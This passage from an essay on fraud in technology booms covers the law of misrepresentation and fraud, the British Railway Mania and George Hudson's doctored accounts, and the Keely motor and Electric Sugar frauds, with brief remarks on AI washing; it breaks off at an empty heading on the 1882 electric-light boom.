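# Fraud and misrepresentation in technology booms, and what they predict about AI

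## What counts as fraud in a technology boom

A technology boom is a period when a lot of money enters a new field quickly. British investors poured savings into railways in the 1840s, and later generations did the same with electric light, bicycles, radio and the internet. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest case. These booms also attracted people who lied about what a machine could do, how many customers wanted it or how much it earned.

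New technology makes such lies easy to tell and hard to check. An investor in a brewery can compare it with other breweries, but an investor in an electric light company in 1880 had little to compare it with. Electricity meters did not exist yet, and nobody knew whether the profit would come from selling bulbs or selling current. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Goldfarb and Kirsch, 2019), a study of 58 innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, treats this uncertainty about who will profit, and how, as necessary for a speculative episode. The uncertainty also leads to many honest mistakes, and judges have had to work out how to tell them from lies.

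### Misrepresentation and fraud

A misrepresentation is a false or misleading statement that someone relies on when investing or buying, whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. Suppose a company tells investors that its new fruit-sorting machine handles 2,000 apples an hour when it handles 900. That is a misrepresentation even if the sales manager misread an engineer's note. A true statement can also mislead, for example if the machine did sort 2,000 apples in an hour, but only once and with fruit that a worker had already graded by hand. The Ninth Circuit's *18.1 Securities—Purpose and Selected Definitions*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western United States, covers statements that are literally true but leave the listener unaware of the actual situation. Courts treat silence more leniently. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities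 fraud, a company that leaves out a fact is generally liable only if the omission makes something it did say misleading.

Fraud is knowingly or recklessly misrepresenting something to get money or another advantage. For example, a manager who knows that a figure is 900 but prints 2,000 to sell shares is committing fraud.

The leading English case on the difference between fraud and honest error is *Derry v Peek* (1889). In February 1883 the directors of the Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company told prospective shareholders that an Act of Parliament gave the company the right to use steam instead of horses. But the Act allowed steam only if the Board of Trade, a government department, consented. Sir Henry Peek bought shares, the Board refused consent except on certain stretches, and the company failed. Peek sued five directors for deceit. The House of Lords found for the directors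 because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

Lord Herschell, who gave the main opinion, held that a false statement is fraudulent when the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, without caring whether it is true or false. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The grounds for a belief matter only as evidence of whether the speaker held it. If they are bad enough, a court may conclude that nobody really did. A director who deliberately avoids finding out the truth has no honest belief, and one who lies in the hope that shareholders will prosper still commits fraud.

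Herschell reached this result "with some reluctance". He saw much to be said for making the issuers of such documents liable for careless falsehoods as well, but thought that Parliament would have to do it. Disclosure rules are laws of that kind, which make sellers of securities (shares, bonds and the like) publish specified facts and hold them liable if the facts are false. Under a strict enough rule, the fruit company could owe its shareholders money for the misread note.

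American lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as "a mental state embracing intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud". The Court has not directly decided whether recklessness is enough, but according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation Reform* almost all the lower courts accept it. On that view, a manager who prints a speed of 2,000 because it looks good, without asking the engineers, has scienter. Unlike Herschell's test, which depended on belief, the Ninth Circuit's instruction for criminal trials, *15.47 Securities Fraud*, bases recklessness on conduct. It requires an extreme departure from ordinary care, with a danger of misleading investors so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it. Prosecutors need not show that the defendant profited or that any investor lost money.

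### Facts that matter, and sales talk

A false statement must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably think the fact important in deciding whether to buy or sell. Claiming that a machine runs at twice its real speed is material, while misstating the colour of its casing is not. The Ninth Circuit's *18.3 Securities—Misrepresentations or Omissions—Materiality* tells jurors to judge by the circumstances at the time of the statement, so a claim does not become material merely because the company later failed.

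Puffery is sales talk too vague to prove true or false, and the law does not punish it. A company that calls its product "the finest sorting machine of the age" is puffing, but "twice as fast as any rival" is a claim that someone can test. An opinion may be puffery, or it may contain a factual claim that can be tested. A *National Law Review* article contrasts the phrase "leading manufacturer", which could mean almost anything, with an example from Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan. In her example, a television maker says it believes its sets have the highest resolution because it uses a patented technology that competitors lack. If there is no such patent, calling the statement a belief does not protect the company.

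Courts sometimes draw the line between fraud and optimism in surprising places. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit classed a drug company's talk of a promising cure for COVID-19 as corporate optimism. The same year it rejected an investor's claim over terms such as "cloud-native", partly because the words had no plain or ordinary meaning and the investor had not supplied one. That precedent is awkward in a boom, when much of the vocabulary is new. Courts excuse puffery on the grounds that investors disregard it. *Puffery on the Market* (Osovsky, 2017) examined 233 federal decisions from 2009 to 2013 and set out to test that assumption. The assumption is probably weakest in a boom, because much of what novice investors have to go on is vague enthusiasm.

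### Who sells, and who vouches

A promoter is a person who sets up a company or share issue and profits from selling it to others. For example, someone is a promoter if they buy the fruit-sorting patent for £1,000, form a company, and have it buy the patent from them for £50,000 of its new shareholders' money. The *Guide to Definitions of Terms Used in Form D* (2017), published by the SEC, the American securities regulator, defines promoters to include founders and, with some exceptions, anyone who receives a tenth or more of the shares in return for services or property when the business starts.

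The promoter's main tool is the prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to potential investors. The fruit company's might be a booklet with a drawing of the machine on the cover and the accounts at the back. Nolo's *Prospectus Definition* lists the contents of a modern prospectus, including financial statements, information about the directors, business plans and any lawsuits in progress.

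Few buyers can check a prospectus themselves, so they rely on the approval of gatekeepers, who are outsiders such as auditors, underwriters (the banks that sell an issue), analysts or testers. *Understanding Enron*, the law professor Coffee's account of the energy company's collapse, describes gatekeepers as people who pledge their reputations to vouch for information, and the scandal as a case where reliance on them was misplaced. A professor of engineering who signs a report on the sorting machine is a gatekeeper, but the signature is worth very little if the professor secretly owns shares. Lord Bramwell, another judge in the tram case, complained of something similar. A contractor who hoped to build the line had given some of the directors the shares they needed to sit on the board. The public thought respectable people were risking their money on the scheme, but those directors could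 not lose.

### Four kinds of falsehood

False claims in a technology boom are about the technology, the demand for it, a company's accounts, or access to its shares. Separating them is useful because a different outsider can catch each kind.

People tend to remember false claims about the technology best. The fruit company hides a worker inside the cabinet, or advertises a speed that the machine has never reached. The directors' sentence about steam is another example, since it overstated what the company could do with its machines. So is AI washing, the practice of claiming that a product uses AI when it doesn't, or exaggerating how much or how well it does. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (Elsayed, 2026) gives the example of an "autonomous" service with people working behind it. An engineer with free access to the machine can often expose such claims quickly, so a promoter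 with a bad machine has good reason to keep engineers away from it.

False claims about demand are harder to catch than false claims about whether a machine works. A company may have a working machine and report 400 orders for it, when 380 of them are letters from farmers asking for a brochure. Only the farmers could contradict the company, and they have no reason to read the prospectus.

False accounts misrepresent what a company has already earned or spent. For example, a company may record a machine on free trial as a sale, or pay a dividend out of new shareholders' money, to make the business look profitable. A competent and independent auditor can find this by comparing the books with the bank statements.

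The last kind of fraud is lying about access to the shares: who owns them, how scarce they are, and whether the seller has any. A promoter announces that the public has taken up nearly the whole issue when the promoter's friends hold most of it. A broker sells early shares in the fruit company without owning any. Both can lie this way while describing the machine truthfully, and the lies are easier to tell when the machine is good. Whoever keeps the shareholder register could expose both lies.

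### Boom, bubble and fraud

People often confuse these three words, and the history of "bubble" partly excuses them. In the seventeenth century "to bubble" meant to deceive. When writers such as Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift began to apply the word to financial markets in 1719, they meant that many of the new companies were deceptive as well as worthless (Quinn and Turner, 2020, *The Bubble Triangle*).

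Today a bubble means that buyers are paying more than any reasonable estimate of an asset's value. This is hard to judge for a new company, because its value depends on profits that nobody can yet see. Partly for this reason, the economist Eugene Fama argues that the word has no definite meaning. Quinn and Turner count any steep rise in price followed by a steep fall, so nobody can be certain of a bubble until it has burst. Goldfarb and Kirsch stay closer to the ordinary sense, calling an episode a bubble if investors were fooled and a boom and bust if they made reasonable bets that turned out badly.

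Statistical tests do not settle the matter either. Economists often test for periods of explosive price growth, but *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the spread of a real, widely useful technology can produce that pattern without a bubble. The researchers used productivity, IT investment and patents to estimate how much technology had contributed to prices, then tested the remainder. They found explosive growth in it between December 1999 and March 2000, during the dot-com boom, but none in the AI rally of 2020 to 2025. The AI result is weaker because a boom can itself raise investment and patents, and so hide a bubble from this method.

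A new field can attract a lot of investment without a bubble forming. Charles Brush lit the main square of Cleveland, Ohio, with electric arc lamps in 1879, and the city's business elite financed his company and several that followed. Those investors knew one another, mostly held on to their shares and had good reason to examine their investments carefully. The lamps worked, but many of the people selling shares in electric lighting were crooks. Perhaps forty dubious promoters tried to raise money in Cleveland, and Goldfarb and Kirsch find little evidence that they raised much. In London, where small traders could buy shares on two weeks' credit, the same Brush system became part of a speculative bubble in 1882.

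A bubble can also form when the facts are public. In February 2000 the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, more than the chain Toys "R" Us, which took in as much in a single day as eToys had in all of 1999. The chief executive of eToys, Toby Lenk, said publicly that the company was losing money fast on purpose, to build its brand. If the price was absurd, his statement did nothing to hide it. Dutch tulip bulbs in 1636 and 1637 were the reverse of Cleveland, because their prices soared and collapsed without a wave of new companies. Fraud can also occur without a bubble or a new technology, as when a seller of ordinary tractors forges an order book in a quiet year.

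Neither a technology's success nor a crash therefore shows whether the people who sold shares in it lied. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026), which compares AI with earlier booms, distinguishes whether a technology survives from whether future cash flows can justify the prices investors paid. Investors in railways and the internet lost money even though both technologies survived. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) also distinguishes overpriced shares from overbuilding, as when American railway companies in the nineteenth century borrowed to lay more track than anyone needed at the time, and many went bankrupt even though railways were useful.

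### Reasoning from past booms

The historical record of fraud is skewed, because we can study only the frauds that came to light, usually after somebody lost money and went to court. The tram prospectus was false on the day the directors issued it. If the Board of Trade had then consented to steam, Peek would have had nothing to sue over, and the law reports would not mention the false sentence. An unknown number of companies must have overstated what they had, made their claims true a year or two later, and been remembered as visionary.

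Judging promoters by how absurd they sound can also make a genuine business look like a fraud, as it would have with the Bell company in 1879. A historian of the telephone wrote in 1910 that ordinary people had thought the idea of talking at a piece of sheet iron too freakish for use outside a laboratory. In mid-1879, Bell shares with a face value of $100 sold for $50. Within months, after the company settled with its main rival, the last of them sold for $600.

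Studying only scandals also reveals little about what sets them apart. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that even if every Triple Crown winner ate plenty of oats, a researcher would have to check what the losers ate before crediting the oats. Fraudulent promoters have staged impressive public demonstrations, but so did Brush, whose lamps worked. To allow such comparisons, Goldfarb and Kirsch took their 58 innovations from lists of important technologies, including some, such as polyester and the laser, that never set off a boom and bust. They then tested the resulting theory on 30 more recent innovations.

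Some of the best-known stories are not true. Much of the popular account of the Dutch tulip craze comes from Charles Mackay, a Scottish journalist who relied in 1841 on second-hand versions of pamphlets attacking the trade. Quinn and Turner found that satire and propaganda also came to be accepted as fact through repetition in several other episodes.

There are not many booms. Quinn and Turner list twelve major bubbles in three centuries and explicitly tie four to new technology: railways, bicycles, the 1920s cluster of radio, cars, aircraft and electricity, and the internet. A broader count helps only a little. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked for every American industry whose shares had more than doubled in two years, both outright and relative to the market. They found 40 since 1928, so few that Greenwood warned of "limited power" in 2018 slides for the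 Jacobs Levy Center, a finance research centre, meaning that a real pattern could easily go undetected.

They found that a sharp rise in an industry's share prices did not, on average, predict unusually low returns afterwards, but did predict a much higher chance of a crash. Evidence of this kind can show that a type of event has become more likely, but not which year it will happen. Goldfarb and Kirsch likewise claim only that certain conditions make a bubble more likely. For fraud, it is reasonable to predict which of the four falsehoods a given market makes easy, whether they tend to come early or late in a boom, and what sort of buyer they reach. Those patterns depend on things that change slowly, such as who can buy shares and who checks companies' accounts.

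Predicting which particular companies are frauds is harder, because when frauds are rare, even a good warning sign can flag mostly honest companies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 companies in a boom are frauds, and a warning sign appears in four out of five frauds but only one out of five honest companies. That sign would be excellent by the standards of this field, but it would flag 190 honest companies along with 40 frauds. An investor who treated every flagged company as a fraud would be wrong more than four times out of five.

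## Railway promoters and doctored accounts in Britain, 1840s–1868

By 1844 few people in Britain doubted that railways worked. The first modern passenger line, between Liverpool and Manchester, had opened in 1830, and trains now ran on about 2,000 miles of track. Promoters therefore had little need to lie about the technology. They exaggerated how many wealthy people had bought the shares, and some directors falsified the accounts once the lines were open.

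The boom that historians call the Railway Mania began in late 1843, when a good harvest and low interest rates revived the economy, according to the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010). Every line needed its own Act, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. Parliament authorised 805 miles of new railway in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. Construction spending peaked at about £44 million in 1847, when the government's whole budget was about £50 million. An index of railway shares fell from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849.

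### Floating a line

Suppose some Norfolk merchants and solicitors wanted to raise £1,000,000 to build a line, in 50,000 shares of £20 each. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) describes the procedure they would follow. They would first form a provisional committee of respectable people to front the scheme until the company legally existed. Then they would publish a prospectus in the newspapers inviting the public to apply for shares. The committee would choose among the applicants and send each successful one a letter of allotment. The applicant would pay a deposit of 10%, or £2 a share, sign a contract to pay the rest, and receive a certificate called scrip.

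The promoters had to lodge their plans by 30 November for the next session of Parliament, along with a contract in which named subscribers promised three-quarters of the capital, here £750,000. If Parliament passed the Bill, the company was formed and began to build. It collected the other £18 a share over several years, in instalments known as calls. If the Bill failed, subscribers got back whatever the lawyers, engineers and committee had not spent.

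Promoters could buy names for their committees. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) reports that in September 1845 an anonymous Fellow of the Royal Society advertised that he would join any company's committee in return for shares he could resell, without risk to himself, at a profit of at least 5%. The tram directors of the 1880s, who got their shares from a contractor, had much the same arrangement.

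Letters of allotment were also open to abuse. Shares in new lines often jumped as soon as trading began, so the holder of a letter promising 100 shares could sell it for, say, ten shillings a share, making £50 without having paid anything and leaving the buyer to pay the £200 deposit. Contemporaries called people who applied for shares only to resell them stags. If the price fell, a stag who had given a false address could disappear, leaving the company without a shareholder for those shares. Committee members were better placed than any stag because they decided who got the letters.

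Odlyzko points out that anyone who did pay the deposit held something close to an option. If the scrip rose from £2 to £3, its holder made 50%, although the full price of the share had risen by only 5%. The law did not allow people to trade scrip, but the certificates belonged to whoever held them, and brokers dealt in them freely. The original subscriber stayed liable for the calls. A later buyer who wanted money back from the promoters had a doubtful claim.

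Parliament wanted the subscription contract as proof that people with money stood behind a line, but promoters sometimes padded it. According to the investment firm Winton (2018), a parliamentary report found that two brothers who had subscribed for £37,500 were the sons of a charwoman and lived in a garret on a guinea a week. It is hard to know how common this was. When the vice-chairman of a rival railway attacked the London and York company's list, an inquiry found only four fictitious subscribers out of 1,101. Campbell and Turner argue that promoters had good reason to keep their lists clean, because the accusation alone kept the London and York from getting its Act. But the inquiry was counting false names, addresses and occupations, so it might have missed real people who signed for money they did not have.

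The railway press was a poor check on promoters because it depended on their advertising. In the autumn of 1845 Britain had more than two dozen specialist railway papers, two of them dailies. Even the most reputable, the *Railway Record*, sold favourable coverage. In 1846 its editor sued a promoter for £12 10s, the fee for a favourable notice that the promoter had written and the paper had printed as its own. Some enthusiasm was sincere. In October 1845 Charles Mackay, whose book helped popularise the legend of the tulip craze, was editing the *Glasgow Argus* and told readers that with railways "the foundation is broad and secure". Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, found that the later edition of Mackay's book covered the mania only in a footnote.

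### Who bought the shares

Satirists of the time suggested that widows, clergymen and paupers had financed the Mania. Campbell and Turner checked this against two lists that Parliament printed. One named every subscriber to 209 schemes lodged in the year to November 1844, and the other named everyone who had put £2,000 or more into the 556 schemes lodged a year later.

Merchants supplied 30.7% of the capital, women and clergymen 1.2%, and the working classes about 0.1%. The top 1% of investors put up nearly a third of the money. Many subscribers had owned shares before. At least 30.6% of those living in Scotland, for example, also held shares in Scottish banks. Committee members provided 18.5% of the capital in the schemes they promoted, so these insiders were not simply offloading shares on the public. Their investments did no better than other people's on the first day of trading and worse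 in the long run.

These lists are better evidence of who started the boom than of who lost money in it. The second leaves out small subscribers by design, and both record only the people who signed first, who usually made the largest gains, and not those who bought their scrip afterwards. The share registers of the Great Western Railway are more useful for studying later buyers. Campbell and Turner compared the holders in 1843, 1845 and 1848 and found many more losers than winners, because so many people had bought near the top. Women and inexperienced investors were more likely to be among the losers, while merchants were more likely to have sold in time. Naive investors therefore seem to have joined the Mania late and lost money, but it did not need them to get started.

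*The railway mania of 1845‐1847* (2003) reports that the accounting historian R. A. Bryer saw the mania as a scheme by the London rich, with government help, to swindle middle-class investors in the provinces. The subscription lists make this hard to believe. Londoners themselves put up 29.9% of the subscribed capital, a larger share than their numbers would suggest, and they did so while prices were rising.

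Experienced investors made the same mistake as nearly everyone else, overestimating what the new railways would earn. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 published figures were enough to show that the new lines could not, on average, earn what people expected. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, judges investors less harshly, finding that they correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends and failed only at longer range. The two views are largely compatible. Investors who can forecast only short-term dividends are easy to mislead for as long as a company keeps up its dividend.

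### Moving costs to capital

A railway kept two accounts. Money from shares and loans went into the capital account, which paid for land, track and engines. Fares and freight charges went into the revenue account, which paid for coke, wages and repairs. The money left in the revenue account was profit, which the directors could divide among the shareholders.

Suppose a railway earns 100 in half a year and spends 90 on running its trains, leaving a profit of 10. The directors then claim that 40 of the 90 was spent on improving the railway, and they move it to the capital account. The revenue account now shows costs of 50 and a profit of 50, and the directors declare a dividend of 50. Since the railway made only 10, the other 40 has to come from money that new shareholders paid in for construction. Every receipt is genuine and the books still balance. If the company's capital is 1,000, its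 shares seem to yield 5% for the half-year instead of the true 1%, which helps to sell the next issue.

The directors must then repeat the trick every half-year, with new money each time. When the new money stops, the dividend drops at once from 50 to 10. Shareholders also discover that part of the capital recorded as spent on the railway went on coke that the engines burned long ago. The American telecommunications company WorldCom also recorded running costs as capital spending, a century and a half later.

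Some costs were hard to classify even in good faith. A company that replaced worn rails with heavier ones was partly repairing the line and partly improving it, and in the 1840s there was no accounting standard for dividing the cost. Directors could also use timing to make a company look more profitable. In a simplified example from Odlyzko, a company with 250 miles open counts the takings from all of them but pays dividends only on the capital that built 150, because shares in a new branch earned nothing until the whole branch was open. Shareholders made matters worse by pressing companies to pay out their reserves, including the funds set aside for wear and tear, because they distrusted managers. This left companies with less to fall back on when traffic was lower than expected.

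### George Hudson

George Hudson was a former draper from York, a Member of Parliament and the most powerful railwayman in the country. McCartney and Arnold (2000), in *George Hudson's financial reporting practices*, calculate that he controlled nearly 30% of the track operating in the United Kingdom in 1849. His companies paid good dividends, so shareholders of the Eastern Counties Railway, a poor line running north-east from London, were delighted when he became its chairman in 1845, according to the Great Eastern Railway Society.

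Some of what followed was done openly. At the half-yearly meeting of August 1847, Hudson recommended paying the interest due on a class of newer shares out of capital, arguing that the line built with that money did not yet have its full traffic. The shareholders at the meeting agreed to this knowingly, but a stranger who bought Eastern Counties shares because of the dividend may well have been deceived.

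In April 1849 The Spectator reported evidence given to a shareholders' committee that the company had charged more than £150,000 to capital over three years, although much of it belonged under ordinary running costs. Some of the money had bought coke for everyday trains, which was plainly not an improvement to the line. During the same series of inquiries, shareholders learned that Hudson's companies had also manipulated their traffic and revenue figures, according to the Science Museum Group's *George Hudson*.

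Hudson's fall had begun in York on 20 February 1849, at a meeting of another of the four groups, the York, Newcastle and Berwick. The company had bought shares in a neighbouring railway from Hudson for more than the market price. The Spectator noted that the proceedings left some of his business transactions "in a curious position". The shareholders set up a committee, and other lines did the same. On 19 April Hudson resigned as chairman of the Midland Railway in a long letter to its shareholders, quoted in Railway Wonders of the World.

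In May the Eastern Counties shareholders petitioned the House of Commons, where Hudson still had a seat. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Hudson denied "designedly" moving items from revenue to capital. He was denying scienter, or knowing deception, forty years before *Derry v Peek*, and on questions like the age of a branch line his denial was at least arguable. But it did not answer the findings of the York, Newcastle and Berwick committee. The Spectator reported that the committee found in July that Hudson had bought 2,345 shares in the Sunderland Dock Company for himself and paid for them with at least £62,687 of the railway's money. In February he had transferred the shares to the railway as if it had been the buyer all along.

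Hudson had to repay large sums, lost his parliamentary seat for Sunderland in 1859 and lived mostly abroad, in his later years on a small annuity from friends, according to Grace's Guide. No criminal court convicted him of fraud. The companies' auditors had not exposed his misconduct, and no public official had investigated it. Shareholders discovered it by asking questions, which they began to do only after dividends and share prices had fallen.

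### The warnings, and what the fraud did not cause

From July 1847 the analyst Robert Lucas Nash examined the figures that railway companies sent to their shareholders and repeatedly concluded, in his *Weekly Share List*, that the dividends could not last. The Spectator's *Money Market* column acknowledged in October 1848 that events had proved him right. The London and North Western's dividend had fallen from an annual rate of 10% in July 1847 to 7% twelve months later.

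Nash's contemporaries believed that this work had caused a market crash. Odlyzko (2011), in *The collapse of the Railway Mania, the development of capital markets*, compared that claim with share prices and concluded that the effect was much smaller. Investors had the analysis for about two years and mostly carried on as before. Nash made little money from it, and historians forgot Nash. People instead remembered Arthur Smith, whose 1848 pamphlet claimed that railways made no profit and paid every dividend out of capital. Smith was wrong, because the main lines were still paying dividends, though smaller ones, in the early 1850s, when almost no new capital was coming in.

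In September 1845 *The Spectator* calculated that the railways then in progress would need about £200 million. A return of somewhat more than 5% would require the public to spend some £16 million a year on rail travel, which the paper thought impossible. Three years later its *Money Market* column recalled that papers dependent on railway advertising had sneered at the warning.

The underlying problem was that the new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had typically promised to build for about £20,000 a mile and earn revenue of £2,000 a mile each year. Actual costs ran 50% to 100% higher, and revenue on the new lines was mostly between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. The East Anglian Railway is an extreme case. Its promoters told Parliament that it would cost £8,786 a mile and earn £1,070 a mile each year, but it cost £18,342 and still earned only £687 in 1855. Odlyzko argues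 from such figures that accounting fraud hid the poor results for a while but did not cause them. Construction costs, for example, stayed just as high after the crash, when professional accountants were checking the books. That seems right about the losses as a whole, but the delay in revealing them harmed people who bought shares in 1847 or 1848 because the dividend looked safe.

Historians have also overstated how common the fraud was. Arnold and McCartney traced about three dozen claims in the literature that Railway Mania companies had paid dividends out of capital, and found every one badly supported. Fifteen rested on incorrect references. Odlyzko adds that there were proven cases beyond Hudson's lines, and many borderline ones.

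Railway traffic in Britain kept growing, and total revenue roughly doubled between 1844 and 1851, from about £7.3 million to £15.3 million a year. The network in service grew from 2,240 to 6,890 miles over the same period, while revenue per mile fell by about a third, from £3,280 to £2,220.

### The law from 1844 to 1868

Parliament had passed an early disclosure law against fraudulent companies just before the peak. The Joint Stock Companies Act of September 1844, which William Gladstone steered through after an inquiry into bogus companies, made promoters register a new company with a public registrar before advertising it. They had to file its name, its purpose, their own names and copies of its prospectus. The company later had to give its shareholders a "full and fair" balance sheet and appoint auditors.

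The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 did little to restrain railway promoters, mainly because it largely exempted companies that needed their own Act of Parliament. A railway had to register provisionally, and Parliament was then supposed to examine it, but the speculation in allotment letters and scrip took place between those two stages. The registrar filed papers and had no power to check whether they were true, so a hopeless scheme could print "provisionally registered" on its prospectus as if it were an endorsement. Parliament faced hundreds of Bills in a session and could not study every subscription list or estimate of cost.

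Another law, the Companies Clauses Consolidation Act of 1845, governed railways after Parliament had authorised them. It appeared to forbid the practice Hudson used, paying dividends that reduced a company's capital, but it did not say which costs counted as capital. A director could therefore get around the rule by reclassifying running costs such as coke as capital. The auditors were shareholders, and the Act did not require them to have any training.

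After Hudson's exposure, a committee of the House of Lords under Lord Monteagle spent much of 1849 inquiring into the audit of railway accounts. It heard how weak the existing audits were and favoured an independent check. The railway companies disliked the idea of government auditors, many of their directors sat in Parliament, and the bills that followed did not become law. Shareholders protected themselves to some extent by hiring professional accountants. In 1856 Parliament dropped compulsory accounts and audits for ordinary companies, at about the time it made limited liability generally available.

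Parliament changed the law for railways only after another crash. The boom of the 1860s added about as much mileage as the Mania had, and Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, blames opaque accounts and looser regulation for letting companies raise the money by stealth. A banking panic in 1866 left several railways unable to pay their debts. An Act of 1867 barred a railway from declaring a dividend until its auditors had certified that the accounts were full and true and that the dividend was properly due after deducting all the expenses that should come out of revenue.

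The Regulation of Railways Act of 1868 required every railway to publish half-yearly accounts using forms printed in the Act. The accounts had to show capital and revenue on separate sheets, a breakdown of capital spending in the half-year, and running costs under fixed headings such as locomotive power and maintenance of the line. An engineer had to certify that the track was in good repair. An officer who knowingly signed a false statement risked a fine or prison.

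In the worked example, the directors could still have called 40 of fuel and repairs an improvement. But they would have had to enter it as a specific item of new work, and their fuel bill would have looked oddly low compared with those of other railways running similar trains. An analyst like Nash could have spotted that quickly, without waiting for a shareholders' revolt.

The forms covered only railways. Most other British companies could publish whatever accounts they liked, and Parliament did not require them to have annual audits again until 1900.

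## Electric light, secret machines and bicycle companies, 1870s–1900

Nobody doubted that George Hudson's trains ran, so his shareholders could catch him by going through the books. In the later 1870s inventors demonstrated the telephone and then electric light, and people who had scoffed soon looked foolish. That made it easier to sell shares in a machine that did not work.

### The Keely motor

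John Keely, a Philadelphia mechanic who had once been a carnival barker, announced in 1872 that he had found a new source of power. Within months his backers formed the Keely Motor Company with a nominal capital of $5 million. In November 1874 he blew into the nozzle of a device for half a minute, poured in five gallons of tap water and adjusted some valves. A gauge showed a pressure of 10,000 pounds per square inch. Keely said he had broken the water down into a powerful vapour, or "ether". Investors paid $50,000 in cash for the rights to six states. At later shows he used his devices to lift weights, saw wood and, in 1884, fire a gun for a party of government officials.

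A hidden tank of compressed air, filled beforehand, can do all of this when someone opens a valve. The machine looks like a source of energy until the tank runs down. In 1885 Keely told a sceptical reporter that one of his engines had once run for 40 days. The reporter asked for a half-hour run, but the engine slowed steadily and stopped in less than fifteen minutes.

Lieutenant Edmund Zalinski, who was developing an air-powered gun for the US Army, had proposed a better test the year before. He asked Keely to empty a reservoir in front of the guests and refill it with the generator. Keely had often said that he could raise his force in seconds, but he told Zalinski that refilling would take two hours. Keely also claimed to have broken all his gauges at 50,000 pounds per square inch. When Zalinski offered him a new one to break, Keely replied, "I do not believe in pressure gauges, anyhow."

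Keely kept visitors away from the inside of his apparatus and the thin "wires" that connected its parts. He also kept his method from his shareholders, saying at first that he needed patents around the world. They sued, and in 1882 a judge ordered him to explain it. The company chose William Boekel to learn the secret, and that December Boekel assured the shareholders that Keely had discovered everything he claimed. The following August, a reporter found that Keely had still not told Boekel how the motor worked. In 1888 another court jailed Keely for three days for refusing to explain the machine in a separate lawsuit, but Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled that the order had been premature.

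Keely's most important supporter was Clara Bloomfield Moore, a rich widow who gave him $100,000 and a salary and wrote books and articles about his work. In 1895 and 1896 she brought in experts, who disagreed. Alexander Scott, a local electrical engineer, concluded that Keely was using compressed air and that one of the supposedly solid wires was a tube. Wentworth Lascelles Scott, from London, told the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, that Keely had proved that an unknown force existed. Moore suggested cutting the wire to settle the matter. Keely refused, and she reduced his salary.

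The full exposure came only after Keely died in November 1898. The *Philadelphia Press* sent engineers and professors to his workshop, where they took up the floors and removed a wall. They found concealed tubes and, in the basement, a three-ton sphere for compressed air. Scientific American's *Investigations at the Keely Laboratory* (1899) said the discoveries seemed to confirm what the magazine had argued in 1884. The company's president replied that the tubes were left over from experiments Keely had given up years before. Keely's supporters, mostly investors, went on defending him, according to *The Etheric Force Machine*, an account from the US National Endowment for the Humanities, which also reports that he had built more than 2,000 machines.

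Sceptics had been right in print for fourteen years without stopping Keely, partly because he, unlike Hudson, never had a dividend to keep up. He only had to promise a date, and each time he missed one he could say the research was harder than expected. Officials also showed little interest in protecting the buyers. The Auckland Star's *Exposure of Keeley's Motor* concluded in April 1899 that if people would shovel dollars into a swindler's hands, that was between them and him.

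### Electric sugar

Henry Friend, who called himself a professor, said he could use electricity to refine raw sugar for 80 cents a ton, less than a tenth of the usual cost. He first approached Theodore Havemeyer, whose family controlled much of the sugar refining industry. Havemeyer wanted to see the process before putting up money, so Friend looked for investors who knew less about sugar.

Visitors to Friend's house in New York brought a barrel of dirty raw sugar and a clean, empty barrel. He asked them to leave the room, saying the process was secret, and tipped the raw sugar into a pipe that led to the river. Upstairs, his wife Olive or another helper poured refined sugar through a hole in the floor into the clean barrel. After a couple of hours, Friend invited the visitors back to see the refined sugar.

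The visitors supplied the raw sugar and could examine the refined sugar as closely as they liked, which must have made the test feel fair. But they had only Friend's word that the refined sugar came from the raw sugar they had supplied, and anyone who had stayed in the room for ten minutes would have exposed the fraud. The truck company Nikola and some AI firms have staged similar demonstrations that hid the important part.

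The Electric Sugar Refining Company began in 1884, with Friend owning 60% of it. Cotterill, a former London solicitor who became its president, and some American investors bought a tenth for $100,000. English buyers paid about $300,000 for the rest. The shares rose from $100 to as much as $625 in 1888.

In 1885 *The Sugar Cane*, a trade magazine, pointed out that five men had vouched for the process by testifying to a demonstration none of them had attended, and that some of them had an interest in promoting the company. One of its officers, James Robertson, honestly believed in the machine, and fellow members of his small Christian denomination, the Christadelphians, bought shares because of him. Some refiners who thought the process impossible also bought shares as a hedge, so an outsider would have been wrong to take their purchases as a sign of confidence in it.

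*The Sugar Cane* also asked why the company was not yet refining even ten tons a day, which would have earned it a small fortune. That question could expose a fraud without access to the machine, because a company that could cut costs by nine-tenths would hardly need investors. It would have worked less well on Keely, who always said that his invention was unfinished.

Friend died in March 1888, and his wife's family kept up the demonstrations. The company refused several times to let J. B. Wallace, a Liverpool sugar dealer, inspect its refinery in Brooklyn, so he cabled his friends to sell. At the end of the year Cotterill travelled to Michigan to get the secret from Olive Friend, and her uncle told him the whole thing was "humbug". On 2 January 1889 Cotterill and his colleagues broke into the locked room at the refinery. It contained no special machinery, and the cases supposed to hold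 the equipment were full of refined sugar.

Olive's stepfather, William Howard, got nine years and eight months of hard labour. Olive and her mother pleaded guilty to grand larceny and served only the time they had already spent in jail. In 1892 the company's officers sued Olive for some of the $196,000 they said they had paid the Friends. Her lawyers argued that the officers must have known about the fraud well before the collapse, and the officers lost.

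### The electric-light boom of 1882

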